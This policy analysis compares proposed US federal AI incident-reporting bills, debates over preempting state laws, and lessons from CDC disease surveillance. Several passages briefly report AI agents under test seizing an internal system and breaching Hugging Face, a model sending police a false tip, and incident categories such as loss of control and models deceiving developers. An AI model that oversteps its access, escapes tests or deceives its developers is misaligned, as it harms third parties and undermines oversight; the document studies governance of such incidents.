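That press release accompanied a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had breached Hugging Face. The bill kept the draft's rules on frontier models and dropped most of the rest. As of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and no action after the bill's referral to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee.

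The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. The 72 hours would start when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, as in New York. Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days after enactment to set up a confidential reporting system that the public could also use.

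The bill defines "critical safety incident" more broadly than the state laws do. Theft of model weights would count even if nobody got hurt. So would loss of control of a model, which the bill does not define. Deception of the developer would still count only if it demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

The duty to report and the penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day would apply to every frontier developer. California and New York can fine only large frontier developers. The bill's tiers count AI spending as well as revenue, so a laboratory that had raised billions but sold little would face heavier duties. Developers in the "large" tier, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to send Commerce a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, unless they and Commerce agreed on another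 schedule.

Under the July text, the new Under Secretary might not hear about the most urgent incidents. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction. The 72-hour duty to report to Commerce applies "except as provided in" the 24-hour rule, and a developer could read that wording to mean that a call to a county sheriff replaced the report to Commerce. Adding a few words to require both reports would solve the problem.

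The bill also protects reports less well than Moran's does. Its FOIA exemption covers the assessments that independent auditors write about developers, and does not mention incident reports. A company would have to rely on FOIA's general exemptions, although the promise of a confidential system would help it argue that its report was confidential commercial information. Nothing would stop prosecutors or regulators from using a report against the company that filed it. The bill leaves out the whistleblower protections that were in the June draft.

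A critique titled *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* raises a more basic problem. The bill mentions the Under Secretary's appointment only in its definitions and authorises no money for the office. The Under Secretary could charge fees only to cover the cost of registering developers. The July text therefore does not fund anyone to be on duty to read reports that arrive within 72 hours. The June draft handled this better by providing $100 million a year for CAISI.

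### How the two detailed bills compare

| | AI Incident Reporting Act (Moran) | FRONTIER Act (July text) |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Introduced in the House, 25 June 2026 | Introduced in the House, 23 July 2026, and referred to two committees |
| Who must report | Developers that Commerce designates, mainly by model capability | Anyone who has trained or begun to train a model above 10^26 operations |
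| Events that count without harm | Evasion of control, theft of weights, dangerous abilities, some near-misses | Unauthorised access to weights, loss of control, deception that shows increased catastrophic risk |
| Deadline | 7 days, sooner for imminent or continuing serious harm | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Recipient | Secretary of Commerce | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, or law enforcement under the 24-hour rule |
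| Public-records protection | Exempt from federal and state records laws | No specific exemption for incident reports |
| Use against the company | Barred, with exceptions | Allowed |
| Sharing with the FBI and CISA | Allowed but optional | No provision |
| Others who receive reports | Congressional leaders and committee chairs are told of them | State attorneys general who opt in |
| Power to demand more information | Inspections and subpoenas | Further report contents by regulation, and assessments of the biggest developers |
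| Power to stop a model | None | Emergency orders by the Commerce Secretary |
| Maximum penalty for not reporting | $2 million per violation, per day | $1 million per violation, per day |
| Effect on state law | Overrides state records laws only | Overrides state incident-reporting duties |

Neither bill requires Commerce to pass a report to the FBI or CISA. CIRCIA's forwarding duty would partly fill that gap once its final rule took effect. A report of stolen weights would then reach CISA, but a report that a model had deceived its developer without threatening any computer system would probably stay at Commerce.

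The deadlines would have made a practical difference in July. OpenAI's responders discovered on 5 July that agents under test had taken control of an internal system, and the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. If the discovery had been reportable, the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline would have expired on 8 July, three days before the attack. Moran's seven-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, while the attack was under way, unless Commerce had required faster notice. The June draft's 15-day deadline would have expired on 20 July, the day OpenAI worked out what its agents had done.

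Lawyers could dispute whether the discovery counted under either bill. Under the FRONTIER Act, the answer would depend on the meaning of "loss of control." Under Moran's bill, OpenAI might have claimed the exclusion for tests because it was measuring hacking ability, and Commerce might have replied that nobody designed the test to make agents take over the company's own systems. Neither bill clearly covers the false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. The model was not resisting its developer, and the tip would count as "loss of control" only if the term were read broadly.

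Both bills would handle a plain theft better than the state laws do. In the earlier example of weights stolen in March 2027, the FRONTIER Act would have required a report within three days of engineers confirming the theft, and Moran's bill within a week.

### What the December proposals would do with a report

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff has introduced the MONITOR Act, and three House members have released a draft of the SAFE AI Act. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so developers would presumably keep reporting to Cal OES and DFS as well.

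| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats) and Maloy (Republican) |
| Status, early December 2026 | Released without Obernolte as a formal sponsor | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December | Discussion draft, not introduced |
| Who examines models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
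| Main condition on release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government safety standards |

Hashim and colleagues concentrate on testing and blocking powers and do not discuss incident reports. The FRONTIER Act's July text shows what a full procedure looks like, though Trahan's revision may have changed some of the steps:

1. The Under Secretary receives the report and limits access to staff who need to see it. The office must review every developer's report, but the bill sets no deadline for doing so.
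2. State attorneys general who have opted in receive the report. They can sue a developer that reported late.
3. If the developer is in the highest tier, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, the Under Secretary can order an independent verification organisation to examine it. These are private auditors that Commerce would license, and the developer must give them access to its records, staff and systems. The Under Secretary cannot order this for smaller developers.
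4. If an auditor finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Under Secretary has no matching duty to escalate a report.
5. The Secretary can then order the developer to suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company.
6. The Secretary must send the order to four congressional committees within three days.

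The fifth step requires an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a present or impending one, and the bill keeps SB 53's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A report that an agent had escaped and caused $200 million in losses would not justify an order unless it also pointed to much greater harm.

An emergency order would start as a provisional order, which Commerce could issue without a hearing if the danger was too urgent to wait for one. If the Secretary served the order on 1 April, the developer could request a hearing until 11 April, and Commerce would have 30 days from receiving the request to decide. The order would lapse by 16 May unless Commerce had replaced it with a final order, which would last 90 days and be renewable. Courts could not review the provisional order in the meantime, except on constitutional grounds. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and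 a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

Anthropic had no right to such a hearing after the export-control letter of June 2026. Under the July text, federal officials, including the President, could have lawfully restricted a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the procedure in that text. They could still have cited a different reason, such as the diversion of technology to a foreign military.

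The MONITOR Act would give the regulator a different kind of leverage by requiring government approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Schiff introduced it on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. A regulator that received an incident report could ask an independent verification organisation about the cause and consider the answer when the developer applied to release its next model. The regulator would also decide on applications from any company that had hidden an incident from it.

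Requiring approval before release would be less useful against the kind of incident that dominated 2026, because those breaches happened during tests, and a developer can test a model for months before applying to release it. The MONITOR Act's usefulness in these cases would depend on whether its auditors could examine models in internal use.

Developers would probably object most to the delay that licensing could cause, since a rival abroad would not have to wait. Obernolte's warning that rules must not undermine American innovation points to the same concern. Schiff answers that voluntary promises have failed before. In his September essay, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) cites social media and foreign interference online as cases where Congress left companies to regulate themselves. He also endorses independent monitors who would work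 inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in that direction. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before any internal or external use. The evaluators might know about an incident before the company had written its report, and could check the company's account against what they had seen.

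After a serious report, the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order to halt the model or refuse to let the company release it. CAISI could require the developer to keep more human oversight or limit how fast its models' abilities grow. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which could have helped Hugging Face. That liability would give developers a reason to describe incidents cautiously, but a version of Moran's limits on the use of reports would help offset it.

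Hashim and colleagues support the SAFE AI Act but consider its timetable its biggest problem. The emergency powers would start almost immediately, while most other measures would wait 18 months. If Congress passed the act in June 2027, most of it would take effect in December 2028. If the evaluators and any reporting duty were among the delayed measures, the Secretary could halt a model during that time but would have no new way of learning that one was dangerous. So far, the draft addresses the delay only by starting the emergency powers early.

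### Bills that give powers without reports

Other bills focus on the power to act. Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to remain able to slow or shut off their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The Homeland Security Department could order emergency action after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

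One of Moran's two bills would send incident reports to Commerce and the other would let Homeland Security issue the orders, but the reporting bill does not require Commerce to pass anything on to Homeland Security. If both became law, officials would have to agree on a procedure for sharing reports before the first emergency.

In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would have the Energy Department test advanced models before release. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the department would update Congress every year, but the bill had no standing system for reporting incidents. Daniel Ho of Stanford University argued at the time that government needed reports of harmful events as well as testing before release, so that it could respond when things went wrong. The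 Hugging Face breach supports that view, because it happened during testing, the stage the bill relies on to reveal dangers.

By September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Senate negotiators were also working on a separate draft. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that this draft would override state AI laws and impose a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was preparing a kill switch bill.

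Neither the FRONTIER Act's July text nor Moran's reporting bill would create an independent investigator. Researchers have proposed an AI counterpart to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and can subpoena evidence. The nearest precedent in cybersecurity is the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Homeland Security Department set up in 2022 under an executive order, without a statute or subpoena power. In a 2024 report on a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service, the board identified serious failures at the company. The department dismissed the board's members in January 2025 while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. A body that investigates AI-driven hacks would be better protected from dismissal if it had its own statute.

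### What could pass after the November elections?

Congress made little progress on AI bills before the elections. In the House, 11 cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Stanciuc (2026) found no timetable for a Senate vote on any of the main proposals (*Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

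Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027. Hashim and colleagues call the December proposals an "immensely positive sign" and consider it remarkable that none would override stronger state laws. They are more cautious about the vote count, saying that the SAFE AI Act's single Republican supporter is only a start. Democrats will still need President Trump's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate.

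Trahan's revision no longer overrides state AI laws, a change that pleases Democrats but could lose Republican support. LawAI recounts that Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would back a bill with such an override before Trahan agreed. The two are still talking, but Obernolte has not formally joined the revision. A deal between them would probably have to restore some federal override, which other Democrats may now refuse to accept.

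Moran's narrower bill avoids much of that argument. It does not displace state reporting laws, gives companies the legal protection they want and already has a Republican sponsor. That week, Hashim and colleagues published an opinion article in which Moran urged Republicans to answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move quickly. For Democrats, the bill's weakness is that it would give Commerce no new power to stop a model, even after an alarming report.

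The new majority will be able to obtain some of the facts without a new law. House committee chairs can usually issue subpoenas. Casar and other Democrats lacked that power in August, when Anthropic did not answer one of their questions about its network logs. From January a chair could demand those logs, which would help Congress reconstruct the incidents of 2026 but would not warn anyone about incidents that companies had not yet disclosed.

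## What would overriding state AI laws do to incident reports?

A valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also forbid states to legislate on a subject at all. Both are forms of preemption. A federal minimum leaves states free to require more, as many do by setting a minimum wage above the federal one. A federal maximum prevents states from requiring more. For example, a state generally may not require a nutrition label that differs from the federal one. Congress can also bar state rules without replacing them with a federal one. It did this with airline fares in 1978, when it began to phase out federal price controls and stopped states from setting their own.

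Preemption could end the AI incident reports that go to Cal OES and DFS. Whether anyone in the federal government would receive them instead would depend on what else Congress put in the same law.

### From the 2025 moratorium to the December 2026 bills

In 2025 a budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which negotiators cut to five years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that restrict or regulate AI models, probably including incident-reporting requirements. California enacted SB 53 less than three months after the vote.

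President Trump then turned to the courts with an executive order of 11 December 2025, which told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national standard. The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a memo the Attorney General issued on 9 January, created a task force to bring the lawsuits. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute, so the task force has to persuade judges that a state law violates the Constitution or an existing federal law.

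The task force's best-known target is Colorado's AI law. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that it was the only state AI law the order singled out. xAI sued over the law on 9 April, and the Justice Department joined the case that month. The law firm Proskauer said this was apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. Colorado has since replaced the law with a milder one, but legislators were already trying to amend it before the department intervened.

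The Colorado case has little bearing on incident reports. The Justice Department objected that the law, which covered uses such as mortgage lending and hiring, would force models to produce false results or promote ideological bias. Reporting stolen model weights does not raise that problem. No federal lawsuit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act appears to be public.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* describes two arguments the federal government could use against New York. The first is that disclosure rules compel companies to speak, which may violate the First Amendment. This argument applies better to the duty to publish a safety framework than to the duty to send a regulator a confidential report, so a court could strike down the publication duty and keep the reporting duty. The second is that New York would in effect be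 regulating how developers manage their models nationwide. But in National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to a California law on pork sales that mostly affected farms in other states.

The administration would have a much easier case for overriding state laws if Congress passed a preemption clause. The June 2026 discussion draft of the Great American AI Act included a clause that would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models for three years. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, described SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as "federalized" and listed other state laws as preempted, but Roll Call found no such distinction in the draft. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the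 draft turned the current minimum for state AI legislation into a federal maximum.

In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects judges applying the clause to look at what a state law does in practice. In National Meat Association v. Harris (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pig meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law barred the state from doing. On that reading, a state could not have avoided the AI clause just by relabelling its law.

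The draft counted testing before release as part of development. A state might therefore have been able to require reports about a released product, but probably not about an agent that escaped from a test, the typical incident in 2026.

The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, limited preemption to subjects the bill itself covered, including incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office says states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in this area. It cites SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as examples of laws the clause targeted, so the sponsors apparently meant to displace them. A state could still argue that a duty already in force was not new. If California won that argument, Cal OES would keep receiving reports, but the state could not adopt the broader reporting that state officials recommended in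 November.

Trahan published a summary of a revised bill on 19 November, with the text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. By early December, her revision, the MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act draft would all have left stronger state laws in force.

### How California and New York would accept a federal rule

Both states already let their offices accept an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule in place of their own, which would avoid duplicate reports without preempting state law. SB 53, whose text Counsel Stack reproduces, also requires that the federal rule be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

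New York's conditions, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* reproduces them, are nearly identical.

Designation requires a state regulation, so an official cannot approve a federal rule by letter. DFS would have to publish a proposal and consider comments, which would probably take months. A developer that had chosen the federal route could later switch back to the state one. If the federal standard became weaker, the state office would have to revoke its regulation, and the ordinary state duty would apply again.

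This option covers only incident reports. A large developer would still have to send both states its summaries of risks from internal use.

No federal document qualifies now. The law firm Davis Polk notes that New York seems to have written its clause with future federal rules in mind, since no federal standard for these reports exists. The nearest candidates all fall short:

- **The October guidance on control incidents.** It lets each developer score its own incidents, and it does not cover a theft of weights by human hackers.
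- **CIRCIA's final rule.** This will be binding, but its purpose is to protect critical infrastructure from cyber incidents. A model that deceived its developer without threatening a computer system would fall outside it.
- **Emil Michael's early-warning system.** He has not published its standards.

In Congress, Moran's bill sets a seven-day deadline, which is shorter than California's 15 days but longer than New York's 72 hours, so California could probably accept it but New York probably could not. The June draft matched California's 15-day deadline, but its definition of a critical safety incident left out deception of the developer, so even California might have refused it. The FRONTIER Act's July text had a shorter deadline and a broader definition than the June draft, and it came closest to satisfying both states.

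A federal contract can also limit SB 53, even if Congress does not override the law. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, an online summary, the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a Pentagon contract forbade a company to disclose an incident on a classified system, the company might not have to report it to Cal OES.

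### Who would hold a report under each outcome?

The table uses the earlier example of a developer that confirms a theft of weights on 1 March 2027 and gets good evidence on 8 March that the thieves used the model in a deadly hospital attack. It applies the FRONTIER Act's July reporting terms wherever a federal duty exists.

| Outcome | Federal recipient | State recipients | Who decides whether the FBI is told |
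|---|---|---|---|
| No federal law | None | Cal OES, DFS and two Illinois offices | The company or a state official |
| Federal minimum, state duties kept | Commerce | The same four offices, unless a state accepts the federal rule instead | The company, Commerce or a state official |
| Federal maximum with a reporting duty | Commerce | State attorneys general who opt in | The company, Commerce or a state attorney general |
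| Federal maximum without a reporting duty | None | None | The company |

If Congress passes nothing, DFS should have a report by 11 March, and Cal OES should have one by 23 March or later. No federal agency has a right to receive either report.

Under a federal minimum, Commerce would receive a report by 4 March, because the theft itself would be reportable. The states would still receive their reports after the company learned of the deaths. Four state offices and Commerce might then hold slightly different accounts, written on different days. If both California and New York accepted the federal rule, a developer using it would file once with Commerce and send DFS a copy.

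Under a federal maximum with its own reporting duty, Commerce would also receive a report by 4 March. Cal OES and DFS would receive nothing directly. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports, but they are prosecutors and civil litigators, and it is unclear whether they could share a copy with the state's emergency managers. State officials would also lose most of their chance to alert the FBI, and the July text would not have required Commerce to alert it for them.

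A federal law that overrode state AI laws without requiring incident reports itself would let companies choose whether to report. Even the states' requirement to report imminent danger within 24 hours would disappear. The moratorium proposed in 2025 would probably have had this effect. A successful federal lawsuit against SB 53's reporting duty would have the same effect in California, but New York and Illinois would keep their laws unless someone successfully challenged those too.

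In all four cases, duties under other federal laws would still apply. CISA would probably receive a report of the theft if CIRCIA's final rule had taken effect, and a public company might have to tell investors.

### The case for one national rule

Bullock opposed the June draft's preemption clause but makes the best argument for a federal system. If advanced AI becomes a serious threat to national security, the federal government will have to do most of the work of responding, because it has far more money and expertise than any state and is responsible for national defence. Regulators take years to learn a complex job, so Congress should start building federal capacity before an emergency. Federal staff who had read a hundred minor incident reports would be better prepared for a catastrophic one, and they cannot get that practice if the reports go only to California or New York.

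Obernolte and Trahan write in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published by Bloomberg Government, that AI risks "don't stop at state lines". After a theft of model weights, only a few people at the company may understand what happened. Under a single national rule, they would answer one set of questions instead of several. There would also be fewer copies of the report, and so fewer chances for someone to steal it.

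A national rule could still leave states with some power. The June draft would have let state attorneys general receive reports and sue developers, which Trahan's office said would keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure".

The argument is weaker when it relies on the burden of complying with many state laws. An August 2026 commentary in Fortune argues that fear of a patchwork "bears little resemblance to reality". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state and foreign rules, finds that the most demanding state bills failed and that the modest ones that passed match what companies already do. California and New York define an incident in nearly the same way, so a company could write one short statement within New York's 72 hours and send it to both. The burden would grow if states adopted different definitions, which California may do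 if it broadens its law.

### The case for keeping state duties until a federal channel works

Congress can end a state reporting requirement on the day a bill becomes law, but a new federal office would first need staff, rules and a secure way to receive reports. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls this a sequencing hazard, because preemption could remove state law before its replacement exists.

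The FRONTIER Act's July text could have created such a gap because it gave Commerce 180 days to set up a reporting system. If Congress had enacted it on 1 February 2027 and preemption had started at once, Commerce would have had until 31 July to open the system. The developer in the example would have discovered the theft in March, after the state duties had ended and when Commerce might have had no one to read a report. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) supported the bill overall but asked for state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready, according to *What They're Saying* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan.

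The gap could last much longer than 180 days, judging by CISA's CIRCIA rule, which had still not taken effect more than four years after Congress passed the law. Bullock also doubts that Commerce would make the job a priority, because Secretary Lutnick has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

Supporters of preemption can reasonably argue that states would lose little today, because none of the publicly known incidents of 2026 clearly required a report under SB 53, and the recipient of SB 53 reports cannot order a company to do anything. The greater loss would be the laws that states have not yet written. Bullock considers this the most important objection to the June draft, which would have blocked new state laws on AI development through 2029 while the technology kept improving.

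Even so, the case for waiting is stronger. Filing a few extra short reports for a year would take developers little effort, whereas a gap could leave a serious incident with no official recipient. Congress could delay preemption until the federal office had begun accepting reports and had met its own deadlines for some months. The state equivalence clauses already work roughly this way, but they let state officials judge whether the federal rule is good enough. Industry would probably object that a hostile state could refuse forever to accept the federal rule. Congress could give the decision to someone without a stake in it, such as the head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies.

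### Has the dispute delayed a federal channel?

The dispute has probably slowed legislation, because the preemption clause lost the June draft potential allies. The consumer group Public Knowledge, for example, opposed the draft but backed the FRONTIER Act after the sponsors narrowed its preemption clause, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*. The disagreement also seems to be why Obernolte has not joined Trahan's revision.

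But Congress might have moved just as slowly without the push to override state AI laws. Moran's reporting bill would override only state records laws, and it has not passed either. Congress also finished its cybersecurity and spending bills late, and those had nothing to do with state AI laws.

The dispute may also have helped produce a detailed federal bill. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium, which offered almost nothing in exchange for the state laws it would have blocked. To get a Democratic partner, he had to accept incident reporting and independent audits. The drafters could also draw on the state laws, and Bullock notes that the June draft copied some passages almost word for word from SB 53. Without those laws there would have been less to override, and Republicans who wanted preemption would have had less reason to bargain.

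Incidents were at least as important. Trahan has said that the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model persuaded her to support the June draft. When the FRONTIER Act appeared in July, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited that week's news about OpenAI's agents as an incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to Trahan's office. Both the breach and the negotiations over preemption took place in the seven weeks between draft and bill, so it is impossible to tell from the record which did more to shorten the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours.

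The dispute had no obvious effect on the channel the White House began building in October, before Congress had settled what states may do.

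## What can disease surveillance teach about passing reports from states to federal responders?

American states have passed reports of infectious disease to the federal government for more than a century. State law requires doctors and laboratories to report certain diseases to a health department, and the states then notify the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), although no federal law requires this. In California, a company likewise reports an AI incident to the state, but the report goes no further unless a state official decides to forward it.

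*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published about three months before SB 53 became law, cites the federal system for recording vaccine side effects as one existing model. Notifiable disease reporting is a closer match for SB 53 because a state or local office receives those reports first.

### From a diagnosis to the CDC

CDC's *How We Conduct Case Surveillance* describes a process that runs roughly as follows:

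1. A doctor diagnoses a disease that the state has made reportable, or a laboratory confirms one.
2. The doctor, hospital or laboratory sends the patient's details to the health department. This step is mandatory.
3. The health department works to control any outbreak, checks that the patient is getting effective treatment, and offers testing or preventive care to people the patient may have infected.
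4. The department removes the patient's identity and sends a record to the CDC through the National Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System. This step is voluntary.
5. CDC specialists in that disease look for outbreaks and shifts in its pattern, and use the data when they decide which control work to fund.

Participation is complete or close to it. *Data Collection*, an archived CDC page, records that the health departments of every state, five territories, New York City and the District of Columbia notified the agency. States probably keep participating because they have already collected the data under their own laws, so sending a notice takes little extra work, and because they get alerts, funding and help with outbreaks in return.

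### The agreed rules

The CDC and the Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists (CSTE), whose members are the states and territories, agree on the list of diseases and conditions that states should report to the CDC. CDC's *What is Case Surveillance?* says the list has about 120 entries and changes every year.

A change normally begins when a CSTE member sponsors a position statement, which is due 13 weeks before the council's annual business meeting, according to CSTE's *Position Statements*. CSTE accepts extremely urgent proposals up to 48 hours before the meeting. Between meetings, the executive board can adopt an interim statement that becomes CSTE policy immediately. CSTE's (2016) statement on Zika, written during that year's epidemic, covered the criteria for identifying a case, the disease's place on the national list and its urgency. It also recommended that every state pass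 a law or rule on reporting, since the council cannot impose one.

Each disease has a standard definition, which often distinguishes confirmed cases from probable and suspected ones. CSTE's *How to Read Sufficient/Necessary/One or More Notation* explains that the council also writes its criteria as tables for computers, marking which findings are enough on their own and which must occur together. Hospital software can then identify reportable cases without relying on a doctor to remember the rule.

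The protocol that CDC (2026) published for health agencies sorts the conditions by urgency:

| Tier | What the state does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely urgent | Phones the CDC's Emergency Operations Center within 4 hours and sends an electronic notice by the next business day | Smallpox, anthrax from an unrecognised source, plague after a suspected deliberate release |
| Urgent | Phones within 24 hours and sends an electronic notice in the next regular transmission | Measles, polio, rabies in a person |
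| Routine | Sends an electronic notice in the next reporting cycle | Salmonella infection, Lyme disease, plague with no suspicion of a deliberate release |

The same disease can fall into either of two tiers, depending partly on whether someone may have spread it on purpose. Under the protocol, states should report all cases of some conditions, including plague and botulism, "prior to classification", that is, before settling whether a case is confirmed.

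The states send these notices in a common electronic format. CDC software checks the messages, and states can review their submissions and correct errors. The federal government also pays for part of the work. Altarum, a research organisation that advises health agencies, says in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Public Health Data Modernization* that the CDC allocated $4.8 billion after the pandemic to rebuild and modernise public health systems.

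Reports can also go from federal agencies to international bodies. Under the International Health Regulations, a country has 48 hours to assess an event that might be an international health emergency. If it concludes that the event might be one, it has 24 hours to tell the World Health Organization (WHO). In the United States, the CDC analyses the event, but the operations centre of its parent, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), sends the report. The first notice can be incomplete. WHO learned of a human case of H5 bird flu in the United States on 15 November 2025, five days before the CDC identified the exact strain, according to WHO's *Avian Influenza A(H5N5)* (2025).

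That duty may no longer bind the United States. HHS's *U.S. Withdrawal from the World Health Organization* gives 22 January 2026 as the date of the country's formal exit. Just Security's legal analysis, *Has the U.S. Actually Withdrawn from the World Health Organization?*, argues that the withdrawal has not legally happened, because in the 1940s Congress made payment of dues a condition of leaving, and the country still owed at least $133 million.

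### How well has it worked?

Jajosky and Groseclose, two CDC researchers, measured the system's speed for seven diseases with data from 1999 to 2001 in *Evaluation of reporting timeliness of public health surveillance systems for infectious diseases* (2004). The median delay from a patient's first symptoms to the national report ranged from 12 days for meningococcal disease to 40 days for whooping cough. Only 4 percent of salmonella cases reached the CDC within one incubation period, about a day and a half, of the first symptoms. Measured from the laboratory result, the median delay for meningococcal disease was 2 days in one state and 117 days in another.

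Jajosky and Groseclose concluded that, for every disease they studied except hepatitis A, the data came too slowly and unevenly to help much with multistate outbreaks. Part of the variation came from states that waited for confirmation before notifying the CDC, which had asked to hear about suspected cases too. The study shows that a report can pass through every level of the system and still arrive too late to be much use. It covers weekly data from more than 20 years ago, so it does not show how quickly states make urgent phone calls today.

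Many cases never entered the system. *Completeness of Communicable Disease Reporting, North Carolina, USA, 1995–1997 and 2000–2006* (Sickbert-Bennett, Weber and colleagues, 2011) compared diagnosis codes at eight large health care systems with the reports that reached the state. For 49 of 53 diseases, fewer than half the cases were reported, despite the legal duty to do so. About 21 percent of meningococcal disease cases and 20 percent of whooping cough cases were reported, though both diseases need a quick response.

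Those percentages are probably too low, because hospitals sometimes enter the wrong code. The records included nine patients coded as having smallpox, which no longer exists in nature. The differences between diseases are still informative. The state received reports of about 45 percent of salmonella cases, which doctors can identify largely from one laboratory test, and 3 percent of toxic shock cases, which doctors must diagnose from at least four symptoms. North Carolina began requiring laboratories to report most diseases in 1998, and reporting rose significantly in the following years but stayed low.

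During the COVID-19 pandemic, states reported cases to the CDC voluntarily at a much larger scale. The states, the District of Columbia, New York City and four territories all sent case reports, using a CSTE definition and a standard form, according to *Estimates of SARS-CoV-2 Hospitalization and Fatality Rates in the Prevaccination Period*. But the CDC could not make every state complete the form. *Multiple Imputation of Missing Race and Ethnicity* found that 36 percent of cases reported by late September 2020 lacked the patient's race and 47 percent lacked ethnicity. Race was missing from 0.5 percent of records in the District of Columbia and from 99.99 percent in Oklahoma. *Missing Race and Ethnicity Data among COVID-19 Cases in Massachusetts* reports that race and ethnicity were unknown or missing for 42 percent of cases nationwide in March 2021.

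Good reporting does not guarantee a good response. Measles is in the 24-hour reporting tier, yet ABC News' *Measles is surging in the US* (2026) reported in November that international health experts had decided the United States no longer counted as having eliminated the disease's continuous spread.

### Which parts exist for AI incidents?

| Part | Infectious disease | AI incidents, early December 2026 |
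|---|---|---|
| Duty to report to a state | Doctors and laboratories | Frontier developers, in California now and in New York and Illinois from January 2027 |
| A second source | Laboratories report separately from doctors | Nobody else has a duty, though the public may report in California |
| Agreed list | About 120 conditions, settled by the CDC and CSTE | Near-identical definitions in California and New York, but no list shared with a federal agency |
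| Definitions | Standard criteria, some of them machine-readable | Several key terms undefined, including "loss of control" |
| Urgency | States notify within 4 hours, within 24 hours or in the next cycle | Deadlines for developers, none for state offices |
| Format | Standard messages that CDC software checks | A date, a reason and a short written statement |
| Federal money for states | Large grants | No known grants for the state offices' AI work |
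| Federal recipient | CDC | None |
| Onward notice abroad | HHS to WHO, now in legal dispute | None |

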